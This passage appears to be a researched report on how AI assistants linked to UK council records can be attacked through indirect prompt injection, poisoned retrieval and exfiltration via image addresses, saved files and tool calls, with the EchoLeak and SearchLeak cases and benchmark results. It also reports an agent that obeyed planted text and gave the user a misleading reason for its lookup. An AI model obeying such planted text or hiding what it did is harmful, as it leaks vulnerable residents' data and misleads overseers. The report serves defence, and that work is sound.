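# Security of AI assistants connected to confidential council records: prompt injection, data leakage and access control

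## What councils hold and how an AI assistant reaches it

Local councils keep records on nearly everyone who lives in their area, and extensive records on some residents. Many councils now give staff AI assistants that can search those records. An assistant is a product that answers questions from staff or residents, often after searching the organisation's files. It is built on a large language model ("model" for short), a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent is an assistant that can also act through tools, for example by sending an email or updating a case file.

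An AI assistant connected to confidential council records usually also reads messages from people outside the council. An outsider can write text that makes the assistant follow the outsider's instructions instead of its developer's or user's, which is called prompt injection. If the assistant can also send data out of the council, the attacker may be able to exfiltrate confidential records, meaning move them to a place the attacker controls. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put data in or get data out. Records can also leak without an attacker, for example when an assistant shows an officer a file that colleagues shared too widely years ago, or when officers paste case notes into a service the council never approved.

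### The records and the harm of disclosure

A child protection file may hold the name of the neighbour who raised the alarm, a paediatrician's report, the police history of a parent's partner and the address of the foster home. Adult social care files record diagnoses, finances and sometimes the code of the key safe by the front door. Housing officers hold homelessness applications, in which people explain why they cannot go home. Benefit claims list income, bank accounts and everyone who lives at the address. The electoral register links names to addresses, and electoral staff also know which voters have registered anonymously because someone may try to find them. As large employers, councils also hold staff sickness records, grievances and disciplinary cases.

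As head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, John Edwards called all this "some of the most sensitive personal information imaginable", according to UKAuthority's *ICO warns councils over data breaches*. ICO researchers had interviewed people whose data various organisations had lost. Some had moved home, some felt forced out of their jobs and others faced discrimination, the trade publication Local Government Lawyer reported. The ICO found that 55% of UK adults had had data lost or stolen. Of those, 30% reported emotional distress, and almost a third learned of the loss from the media. These figures cover every kind of organisation, so they understate the harm a leaked council file can cause. A bank can replace a leaked card within days, but a family may have to move again if a violent former partner learns their new address.

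Councils were leaking such records long before they had AI. ITPro's *Five councils caught breaching data protection law* reports that the ICO fined Midlothian Council £140,000, a record at the time, after staff sent data about children and their carers to the wrong recipients. Newcastle City Council blamed human error for an email that exposed data on thousands of adopted children, according to ITPro's *A quarter of UK councils 'have been hacked'*. LocalGov's *Data protection* headlines for July 2026 include an administrative error in Nuneaton and Bedworth's electoral canvass that affected 3,000 residents, and a suspended sentence for a former Herefordshire employee who unlawfully opened hundreds of personal records. The largest losses come from intruders. In 2020 attackers reached and encrypted 440,000 files at the London Borough of Hackney, affecting at least 280,000 people, according to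 *Increasing cyber risks to UK local authorities* by the law firm Burness Paull.

An assistant affects all of these. It can draft the email that goes to the wrong person, and it lets a prying employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, find information without opening files one at a time.

### How often councils lose data already

The widely reported 53% rise in data breaches at English councils over five years comes from Passpack, which sells password management software. Passpack sent Freedom of Information (FOI) requests to 100 of England's largest councils and got data from 78, some of it partial. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Data breaches recorded by English councils up 53% over five years*, incidents the councils logged internally rose by 53% between 2021 and 2025, and breaches they referred to the ICO rose by 41%. In the latest year they logged 16,902 incidents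 and made 305 referrals.

The two totals measure different things. Internal logs include near misses and emails sent to the wrong colleague, and an entry does not necessarily mean that anyone broke data protection law. When a council judges that a breach puts people's rights or freedoms at risk, it refers the breach to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. On average, the councils logged about 50 incidents for each one they referred. Eichler (2026) notes in *English council data breaches up 53%* that most incidents are thought to be administrative errors rather than deliberate attacks.

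It is hard to tell how much of the 53% rise is a real deterioration, because several councils attribute their increase to training and easier reporting. Wiltshire, whose count went from 341 to 2,391, cited a "mature reporting culture" and new data loss prevention controls, which are rules that block or flag the movement or processing of sensitive data. If the 53% describes the combined total of the 78 councils, which began at about 11,000, Wiltshire alone supplied roughly a third of the growth, and without it the rise would be nearer 36%. The 41% rise in ICO referrals is harder to attribute to more logging of near misses, though better detection would also push it up. The 305 referrals come to about four per council. The published totals don't separate out incidents that involved AI, but they give the background rate against which a council would have to notice a new kind of leak.

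### Four kinds of deployment

Councils use the word "AI" for products with very different access to records. Four kinds matter for security.

Public chatbots answer residents by text or voice. Redbridge's "Binbot" deals with waste queries, and Hillingdon's automated voice service handles over 40% of the council's calls, according to *AI in Local Government*, a review of 101 published case studies (Fenning, 2026). Anyone can type or say anything to such a system. If it answers only from the council's public web pages, it has little to leak, but the risk grows once the council connects it to accounts or case records.

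In UK councils, the office assistant that staff use is mostly Microsoft's Copilot. Fenning found that it was the most-named technology, appearing in 14 of the 62 case studies that named any. Microsoft sells Copilot in more than one form, and the forms differ in what information they can use. Microsoft says the full product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, draws on the calendar events, emails, chats, documents and meetings that the individual user can access. The basic Copilot Chat works mainly from the web and from whatever the officer pastes or attaches.

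Transcription tools turn meetings and home visits into text, and then into notes or draft assessments. Examples are Magic Notes, a commercial product for social care, and Minute, which the UK government's Incubator for AI built. The Local Government Association (LGA), the councils' membership body, helped run a pilot of Minute with 25 councils chosen from 52 applicants, and more than 400 users tested it. The LGA's *Community led innovation in local government* records that staff tried it in safeguarding reviews, legal case reviews and housing management discussions, among other meetings. These tools create new confidential records, and much of the wording in them comes from people outside the council.

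An agent acts in the council's systems. Most published examples are modest. Birmingham has a bot that indexes 55% of the emails in a mailbox, and Richmond and Wandsworth use voice bots to phone people on waiting lists for support and update their details. Think Digital Partners (2025) suggests that residents might in future report an abandoned car in ordinary language to a system that identifies the request. One council officer told Fenning about a more ambitious aim for social work visits, where a phone on the table would listen to the conversation, fill in the forms and send the referrals.

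That last case began as transcription, and products do shift between these categories. Fenning warns that suppliers are adding AI to software councils already own, which may leave a council with an AI deployment it never chose.

### Which councils use what

Carmarthenshire County Council gave all staff Copilot Chat from 27 October 2025, with a policy on generative AI to follow in December, according to its *Copilot Chat to be available to all Council staff*. In April 2026, Derbyshire County Council staff kept Copilot Chat but lost it inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote, while the council's AI policy stayed the same, according to *Changes to Copilot Chat* (2026). An assistant's reach may therefore change without any change to the policy governing it. At Wokingham Borough Council, all officers have Copilot Chat and a trial group of 380 have the premium version, so colleagues may be using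 tools with quite different reach.

East Sussex County Council is trialling the full product for minutes, drafting, presentations and data analysis. In *Microsoft Copilot 365 (Copilot)*, the council tells residents that the data stays in its own Microsoft tenant (its walled-off share of Microsoft's cloud) in the UK, that nobody trains AI models on it, and that Copilot will not make decisions about residents. These assurances do not address what happens when Copilot reads a hostile document inside the tenant.

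According to *Hi, how can I help?* (Stein, 2026), Lewisham council confirmed that all its staff have Copilot but refused to release its AI policy. Stein does not say which version of Copilot they have. Lewisham officers have also reported that residents who use AI send more enquiries, and that these are longer and often cite legislation. About 500 officers handle this correspondence. Wiltshire faces a similar surge and is exploring AI tools to answer it, according to *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge* (Eichler, 2026). As more letters arrive, the case for having an assistant read them grows stronger, but each one is text from outside the council.

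National figures on councils' use of AI are incomplete. When Fenning wrote in April 2026, the LGA's latest survey dated from December 2024 to February 2025. It found that 95% of responding councils were using or exploring AI, but only a third of councils replied, and the LGA's *State of the sector* (2025) cautions against treating the result as representative. UKAuthority's *County councils face barriers in deploying AI* reports that 85% of 37 county and unitary authorities surveyed in early 2025 were using AI. Of those, 70% used it in adult social care and 54% in children's services.

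The closest figure to a national count from 2026 comes from DTP Group, an IT supplier. It gathered FOI data on 373 councils, NHS trusts, universities, police forces and fire services and found that more than 81% used AI, most commonly Copilot, according to Penrith.town's *Forget Election Turmoil the Quiet Takeover is Happening in Local Councils*. That percentage is for all these bodies combined. For London alone, Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026) mapped the 32 boroughs from published documents, media searches and FOI logs, and found 12 uses in adult social care, seven in housing, two in children's services and two in FOI work. The use in FOI work deserves some care because councils already make mistakes in FOI replies. The ICO reprimanded a London council in 2025 and said its recommendations to that council were relevant to every public authority that answers such requests (*London council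 reprimanded for exposing personal details*, 2025).

Together, these sources suggest that most councils now use AI somewhere and that Copilot is the usual office assistant. They do not show how many councils have connected a model to case files.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a housing officer asks an AI assistant what the council promised a tenant about damp in the bedroom. When the officer asks, the assistant selects relevant passages from stored records and places them in the text the model reads. This step is called retrieval, and the practice of giving the model relevant text in this way is known as grounding. The model did not learn the answer in training. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft does not retrain the model on each customer's files.

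The assistant first turns the officer's sentence into one or more searches. It may add words from earlier in the conversation, such as the tenant's name. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists the user's work data, the web and anything the user attaches among the sources an answer can draw on. Web search puts confidentiality at risk because it sends the query, including any tenant's name in it, to Bing, outside Microsoft 365. Councils can also connect other sources, such as customer databases and local file shares.

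Next the search engine ranks passages. Part of this is keyword matching. Many systems also use embeddings, in which a second, smaller model converts every stored passage into a long list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The engine converts the question in the same way and compares the lists, commonly by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

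Here q is the list for the question, p the list for a passage, q · p the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows in space. A score near 1 means that the arrows point in almost the same direction. The engine keeps only a handful of the best-scoring passages and, if the access controls work, drops any that the officer has no right to open. The score measures how close a passage is to the question in subject, not who wrote it or whether that person deserves trust, so an email from a stranger about damp in that bedroom can outrank the surveyor's report.

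The assistant then joins the developer's instructions, the officer's question and the chosen passages into one long text, which the model reads. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to read, and prompt injection exploits this. The model writes an answer, usually with links to the files it drew on. If the assistant is an agent, the model may instead write a request to a tool, such as "send this email", which other software carries out. The assistant adds the tool's result to the text and the model reads it again, sometimes many times before the officer sees anything.

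| Step | Where outsiders' text can enter | Where data can leave |
|---|---|---|
| The officer asks | A letter or email that the officer pastes or attaches | A question typed into a service outside the council's control |
| The assistant searches | Stored emails, uploaded forms, transcripts, shared files, web pages | Web queries that carry names or case details |
| The model reads question and passages | Nothing new, but text from the earlier steps now takes effect | The supplier's computers, under contract |
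| The model answers | None | Links and images that the officer's browser fetches from outside; text the officer copies onward |
| A tool acts | The tool's result, such as a fetched page or a reply | Emails, referrals, saved files, web requests |

Most of the outside text enters at the search step, and it may have been stored for months by then. The search engine can find an email even if nobody has opened it.

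### A running example

An invented children's services team will serve to keep track of these routes. Its social workers have an assistant that can search their mailboxes, shared files and case system and can act for them. The assistant reads text from outside through five inbound channels:

- emails from families, schools and members of the public, with their attachments
- the online form for reporting a concern about a child
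- files in a folder that the team shares with health and school staff
- transcripts of meetings with families
- web pages that it opens while looking something up

It has four ways to send data out:

- emails to outside addresses
- requests to web addresses, including searches and the images in an answer
- files saved into the folder shared with partners
- referrals sent from the case system to other agencies

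Hostile text could arrive by any of the five inbound routes and records could leave by any of the four outbound ones, which makes 20 possible pairs. For example, a false report on the online form could lead the assistant to email records to a stranger, or a planted web page could lead it to make a web request with a child's name in the address.

Suppose the council blocks the assistant's live web requests and gives it stored copies of web pages to search, makes the shared folder read-only for it and has social workers send referrals themselves. Email is then the only way out. All five inbound channels stay open, because a stored page can still carry planted text, so the count falls to 5 × 1 = 5. With all four outbound channels open, closing an inbound channel would remove four pairs, but that is harder for this team because social workers have to read what parents and teachers send them,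 and a child may depend on the form being open to anyone.

The figure counts the routes open to an attacker. Going from 20 to five does not make an attack a quarter as likely, because some routes are far easier to use than others and an attacker needs only one. Email may well have been the easiest of the four. The count also does not measure the harm, which depends partly on how many records the assistant can reach. An attack through one of those five routes exposes one family if the assistant can open only the case the social worker has on screen, but it can expose 900 if the assistant can search all 900 cases the team has ever handled.

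## How incoming documents can give an assistant instructions

Prompt injection takes two forms, which differ in who gives the text to the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters it themselves. For example, a resident might persuade a council's public chatbot to ignore its developer's rules, but would gain only what the chatbot can access.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a document, email or web page that an assistant later reads on someone else's behalf. The attacker needs no council account and may never see the assistant. The instructions reach the assistant when an officer with lawful access to thousands of records asks an ordinary question and the assistant fetches material containing them to answer it.

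Everyday office work mixes users' instructions with text written by other people. When an officer pastes a resident's letter into Copilot Chat and asks for a draft reply, the model receives the request and the letter as a single message from the user, although the resident wrote most of it.

### Text a council has to accept

A council has much less choice about whose documents its assistant reads than a private firm, which can restrict them if it accepts some drawbacks. Anyone may object to a planning application, and planners have to consider the planning issues that objectors raise. Anyone may send a Freedom of Information request. Complaints, job applications, benefit claims and reports about a child all come from people the council did not choose, some of whom are in dispute with it. Identity checks would help only a little, because hostile text works just as well when the sender's identity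 has been verified.

Many of these documents also contain instructions in the ordinary sense. In an FOI request, the writer asks the council to search its records and send the results to an address they supply. A data thief would want an assistant to do much the same thing. The difference is whether the writer is entitled to the records, which the assistant can't determine from the wording of the letter. It also can't ignore every request in incoming mail if it is to help answer that mail.

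### Why databases got a fix and models have not

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, argues against assuming that the cure for SQL injection will also work for prompt injection. Many security staff make that assumption because they have dealt with the similar problem in databases.

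Most software uses a language called SQL to ask a database for records. Suppose a council website lets residents look up their bin day by street, and builds each query by pasting whatever the resident typed into a line of SQL. If someone types a fragment of SQL instead of a street name, the database may run it, which can expose every record behind the search box. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The website sends the database a query with a gap for the street name, and sends the street name separately. The database fixes what the query means before filling the gap, so it can only look for a street with the name the resident typed, even if they typed SQL. This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

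A model receives instructions and retrieved passages as one stream of tokens, with no separate place for data. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark which parts of the input are data, or run a detector over incoming text. David C thinks each of these methods tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. The NCSC therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

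The argument is about what can be guaranteed, not how often attacks succeed. A model with no enforced boundary could in principle still resist nearly every attempt.

### From a CV to a planning objection

David C gives the example of a recruitment system in which the developer instructs a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A recruiter cannot see white text on a white page, but software that extracts text from a file usually ignores colour, so the model reads the sentence and may act on it.

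The same trick can be used in a planning objection. A neighbour uploads a PDF to the planning portal. The visible text is a complaint about loss of light, but another paragraph, hidden in white text, is addressed to any software that reads the file. The planning officer asks the assistant to summarise all 140 objections. The assistant extracts their text, and the model reads the white paragraph along with the officer's request.

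The paragraph's possible effects depend on what the assistant can do. If the assistant only summarises, the neighbour might get it to overstate how many people object on a particular ground, or to leave out letters of support. The council would then have a distorted record of a public consultation, but no confidential data would have been disclosed. If the assistant can also search the officer's mailbox, the neighbour might instruct it to find the applicant's private correspondence with the council and quote it in the summary, which the officer could then paste into a public committee report. If the assistant can also send data outside the council, it could leak the correspondence without the officer pasting anything.

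The neighbour may not have to hide the instructions. With 140 objections to read, an officer who relies on the summary may never open the neighbour's, so the instructions could be in ordinary black text on its ninth page. A scan for invisible text would miss them.

The neighbour has no right to open the officer's mailbox, but the assistant runs with the officer's permissions, and the neighbour's text gets it to use them. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. Engineers can prevent this in ordinary programs, for example by making the program check whose authority lies behind each request. With a model, that check has little evidence to use, because a request to search the mailbox looks the same whether the officer's sentence or the neighbour's paragraph prompted it.

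David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, since they cannot count on removing the risk. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a model. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that most authorities think the only way to avoid these attacks is to stop using models altogether. The NCSC's advice is more useful to a council because it allows different decisions for different systems. A council might accept the remaining risk for an assistant that sees only published planning comments and reject it for one that can search child protection files.

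SQL injection has been around for nearly 30 years. It peaked around 2010, when a great many websites used databases but few of those sites were protected. Safer defaults spread only after about a decade of leaks. The NCSC fears a similar wave from prompt injection as organisations build AI models into most of their software.

### How a model infers who is speaking

Developers approximate a boundary by wrapping each part of the text in tags that mark its role, such as the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning, its reply, or the output of a tool. They then train the model to give these roles different authority, so that it obeys the user and treats tool output only as information. If the training worked reliably, the neighbour's paragraph would arrive tagged as tool output and the model would not obey it, however it was worded.

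Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags have this effect inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, known as the token's hidden state. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to tell from the hidden state which role's tags surrounded the token. A probe trained on real conversations would soon learn that questions tend to come from users, which has nothing to do with tags. So they took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in all five kinds of tag in turn. With the wording held constant, only the effect of the tags could tell the probe which was which. For a token t with hidden state h, the probe then gives a probability for each role, for example:

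Userness(t) = P(user | h)

A Userness near 1 means that the model represents the token in the way it represents text inside user tags.

The researchers then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, where a command in a fetched document would appear. If tags alone determined the perceived role, Userness should have dropped to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88% in the four models they probed, and the probability for the tool role never rose above 20%. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for this tendency of text that sounds like a user's to register as user text despite its tags.

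To test whether Userness affects behaviour, the researchers ran 1,000 attacks on an agent tasked with summarising a web page. Each page contained the same command to upload a private file, and only the wording around the command varied, across 212 templates. Some templates asserted that the text came from the user. The attacks succeeded in 2% of attempts where the command scored lowest for Userness and 70% of those where it scored highest. Userness predicted success even among templates that made the same assertion about who was speaking, so a few unusually effective phrasings don't explain the result.

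A second set of attacks imitated the model's own reasoning instead of the user. Ordinary planted commands had succeeded against these agents 0–2% of the time, apart from one small model at 26%. When the attackers added forged reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70% on every model. In a related chat test, Ye and colleagues had another model rephrase the forgeries to keep each argument but remove the target model's characteristic style, and success fell from 61% to 10%. Because the arguments stayed the same, this is good evidence that the style causes the failure. The results also show that a model that resists familiar attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

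Ye and colleagues conclude that today's defences work by recognising known attacks rather than by tracking where text came from. This is well supported for the models they studied, but is still a reasonable guess for the strongest models of late 2026. They probed only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and tested attacks on models only up to OpenAI's GPT-5 family, from 2025.

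At least one case with a more recent model fits this pattern. The security vendor Reco planted text worded as an internal routing note in a customer record in Salesforce's Agentforce, a product that runs AI agents over customer records. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and had standing instructions to treat the contents of records as passive data and flag any instructions it found there. It looked up an unrelated company's deals anyway, and told the user it was checking for a clash with existing business. This is a single success that a vendor chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often such attacks work. The set-up is close to a council's case system, though, where someone could use the free-text box on an online form to submit a note that reads as if the duty team had written it.

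### Whether a search finds the planted text

A planted document has no effect until the model reads it. In the planning example, the model is certain to read it because the officer asks for every objection. This is much less certain when an assistant searches years of email and keeps only a few passages. Many demonstrations of indirect injection avoid this uncertainty, for instance by having the user ask about the latest email and making the planted email the latest. One can fairly object that most real planted text would go unread.

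Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested that objection in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They used 11 public document collections used to evaluate search engines, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. From each they drew 100 natural queries, planted a single hostile text for each query, and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Text that contained only the attacker's instructions never did in any collection. When the researchers prepared the text for the query, it reached the top five almost every time in most collections and typically more than 80% of the time in the harder ones. Preparing a text for one query cost as little as $0.21 in fees to a commercial embedding service.

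The size of the collection made no visible difference. What mattered was how well the genuine documents matched the query. To reach a top five, a planted text p has to beat the fifth-best genuine document d₅ on the similarity score that the search engine uses for ranking:

similarity(q, p) > similarity(q, d₅)

In one large collection of web passages, the match score that the attacker's text had to exceed averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. It is therefore harder to attack a question that closely matches dozens of council documents than one about a single tenant's bedroom.

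Chang and colleagues also ran the attack from start to finish on the published emails of Enron, the collapsed US energy company. They wrote ten questions that the owner of one mailbox might ask and planted one hostile email for each. All the agents used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In 80% of runs on a system of several cooperating agents, the best version of the attack got the agents to run a program that stole login keys. A single agent did so in only 2–4% of runs, but it sent a phishing link to everyone in the user's contacts in more than 90%.

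Newer models surpassed GPT-4o long ago, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would follow the instructions in the planted email. The retrieval results should stay relevant for longer, because the search engine picks the passages before the model reads anything. The attack worked against all eight embedding models the team tested, including larger and commercial ones.

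The retrieval results also have limits. The team tested only search by embeddings. Many products combine it with keyword matching or use a second program to re-rank the results, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. An attacker also needs a fair idea of which embedding model the council's supplier uses. Text prepared on one small open model reached the top five only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, although text prepared on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models. The attacker also has to guess roughly what the officer will ask.

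An attacker can guess likely queries more easily at a council than in most places, because someone will search for a planning application by its reference number or ask what a tenant has reported about damp. The unprepared text that never surfaced in the tests also contained nothing about the subject of the query. A real letter about damp is still about damp if it has a hostile paragraph in the middle, so a similarity score would not push it down the ranking. Many systems cut long documents into pieces, so the hostile paragraph would have to fall inside the passage that the search engine selects. Chang and colleagues did not test letters of this sort, which may be the more likely threat for a council.

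### Success rates on recent models

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from the summer of 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's from the same summer. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark released in October, covers models from several companies across 40 tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest set of human attacks, which comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes.

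| Source | Model | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRepublic | GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct, typed into chat | about 0.05% |
| TechRepublic | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | Indirect, in content an agent reads | 3.77%, 3.32%, 2.94% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | Indirect, 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| *INFUSE* | GPT-5.4 | Indirect | 12.6% |
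| *INFUSE* | Average across models | Indirect | 19.6% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Indirect, by human competitors | 0.5% to 8.5% |

In OpenAI's figures, Sol failed about 75 times as often on indirect attacks as on direct ones. The ratio is rough because the two tests also differ in other ways, but a good result on typed attacks is little evidence of how an assistant will handle attacks in incoming documents. A council should therefore ask a supplier which kind of attack it has tested.

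Resistance to prompt injection is improving, at least in Anthropic's models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covers. Cheaper models also matter because they are the obvious choice for sorting a large inbox, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports a marked improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. However, a newer or more capable model is not always safer. In *INFUSE*, 26.3% of attacks on GPT-5 succeeded, compared with 8.4% of those on the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

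Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a remarkable result, but it doesn't refute the NCSC. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. In practice, attackers look for whatever the tests left out. A parameterised query handles such untested attacks, but a well-trained model may not. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

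The success rate of prompt injection depends as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

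Repeated attempts matter because an outsider can write to a council as often as they like. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100, but the published figures are 33.6% and 63%. Repeated attempts help an attacker less than the independence assumption predicts, probably because some situations resist nearly every attempt while others give way quickly. A council's average rate would not show which situations are weak, and a persistent attacker needs only one of them.

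In some respects these tests are harder on the model than real life would be. The competitors whom Dziemian and colleagues studied could see the conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action they had to trigger and could watch the model's response before trying again. Someone who emails a housing team normally has none of this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks occur. However, councils disclose in FOI replies and on their own websites which assistants they use, and an attacker can buy the same product to practise on.

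Comparing suppliers on these numbers is risky. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of Gray Swan's newer tests, in which an automated attacker called Shade inserts hostile text into 85 recorded sessions of real agents. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so its attacks may work better on those models than on others. Replaying a session recorded with one model on another can also cause odd behaviour unrelated to the attack. Test sets also differ in difficulty. The security vendor PromptArmor says that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of office workflows, is the only known benchmark in which any attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in saying so, but if the claim is right, a clean score for that model on another benchmark is due as much to an easier test as to the model's resistance.

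None of these tests used a council's mail, and a supplier can change the model behind an assistant without any decision by the council. A rate in a developer's report may therefore apply to a different model, in a different setting, from the one that reads the planning objections.

A council might not notice a successful attack. In most of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer contained no sign of it. In one scenario, an assistant checked a user's inbox for urgent messages. In the successful attack that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a planted marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user received a normal-looking list of emails. For a children's services team, the missing message could be a school's warning about a child.

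## How a deceived assistant sends data out

An attack that hides a school's warning does its harm inside the council. To steal records, an attacker also has to get them out. Theft by prompt injection needs three conditions:

- the assistant can read confidential data
- it reads text that an outsider wrote
- it has a way to send data out

If any one of them is missing, this kind of theft fails. An assistant that sees only published planning comments has nothing secret to send. An attacker cannot instruct an assistant that searches case files but never reads outside text. If an assistant reads both case files and outside text but cannot send data out, the records stay in the council.

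Most councils can tell whether the first two conditions hold, because they know which mailboxes and folders they connected. The third is harder to judge. An email tool is an obvious way to send data out, but most of the ways researchers have found in Microsoft 365 Copilot used features meant for something else, such as showing a picture. The conditions also don't have to hold in the same conversation. An assistant can read a hostile email on Monday, store something from it, and send data out on Thursday.

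### Four kinds of exit

In the Copilot cases, data most often leaves through the address of an image. When a browser requests a page or an image, the server receives the full web address and normally logs it, so whoever runs the server can read anything written into the address. An attacker can therefore instruct an assistant to end its answer with a link or an image whose address contains a child's surname and postcode. The officer would have to click a link to send the data, but the browser requests an image as soon as the answer appears. The image need not exist, because the request itself carries the data. Most software limits an address to a few thousand characters, which is enough for the location of a foster home, though not for a case file.

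Suppliers restrict this exit with a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The list blocks direct requests to the attacker's server. It does not help if a listed site fetches any address it receives, as some services do to preview a link or analyse a picture. The browser then contacts the trusted site, which contacts the attacker's server. Engineers call this server-side request forgery, a weakness familiar in websites long before AI assistants.

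Saved files are a second way for data to get out. If the assistant can write to a folder that people outside the council can open, anyone with a partner's login can collect what it saves there. A file can also leak data without anyone opening it, because office software processes saved files in the background. If the software follows a link inside a file, it sends out any data contained in the link's address, just as loading an image would.

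Some assistants write and run short programs, for example to total the columns of a spreadsheet. Suppliers run this code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no connection to the network. If the isolation fails, a program written by a deceived assistant can send data directly to the attacker, without having to fit it into a web address.

The last way data can leave is through an ordinary message or tool call. An agent with permission to send email or make referrals can leak records without any fault in the software. When Chang and colleagues got a single agent to send a phishing link to everyone in the user's contacts, it used the email access its developers had given it. The supplier has no flaw to patch in such cases, so the council has to decide whether the assistant should have the tool at all.

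### EchoLeak: an email and an image

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending someone an email. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) describes it as the first zero-click attack found in a major AI application. A zero-click attack works without the victim opening a message, following a link or approving anything. EchoLeak did require the victim to use Copilot, but any ordinary question might trigger it.

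The attack first had to get past Microsoft's filter, which checks incoming text for planted instructions before the model reads it. Aim's researchers worded their email as guidance for the recipient and never mentioned AI, and the filter let it through.

Copilot then had to select the email when the employee asked about something else. The researchers wrote one very long email with many sections, each presented as a guide to a different workplace topic, such as starting a new job or taking leave. Every section repeated the same instructions. A search engine that divides long emails into pieces would treat each section as a separate passage, so a question on any of these topics could retrieve the instructions. Chang and colleagues prepared each planted text for a single query, whereas this email covered many. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but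 does not say how often.

Once the model had read the email, it followed instructions to pick out the most sensitive information it had been given and put it in an image address. Two further defences failed to stop the request. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing them. The content security policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed many of Microsoft's own. The researchers searched the permitted sites for one that would forward a request. They found a SharePoint service that did so if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and then a Teams service that needed no invitation. The email also instructed Copilot to leave it out of the sources cited, so the employee had no obvious reason to look for it.

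The attack could take anything in the model's context, meaning the text available to the model when it wrote the answer. That included the conversation so far and any emails, files or Teams chats that Copilot had fetched for the question. In a council, the loss would depend heavily on when in a chat the attack happened. If an officer asked about annual leave in a new chat, the attacker might get a page of HR policy, but the same question at the end of a long chat about a child's placement could expose details of that placement.

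Ravia calls the fault an "LLM scope violation" because an email from outside the organisation caused the model to use data from inside it. It is another example of the confused deputy problem. Aim knew of no setting that an administrator could have changed to prevent the attack, so configuring Copilot carefully would not have made a council any safer from it.

### SearchLeak: one click on a real Microsoft link

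A year later, the data security company Varonis published its own attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the attack used a hostile link instead of a hostile email. Copilot's enterprise search page accepts search terms as part of its web address, and Copilot treated those terms as instructions. An attacker could therefore write a request into the address and send the link to a member of staff by any messaging service. Staff who checked where the link led would have seen a real Microsoft address.

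After the click, the theft took four steps:

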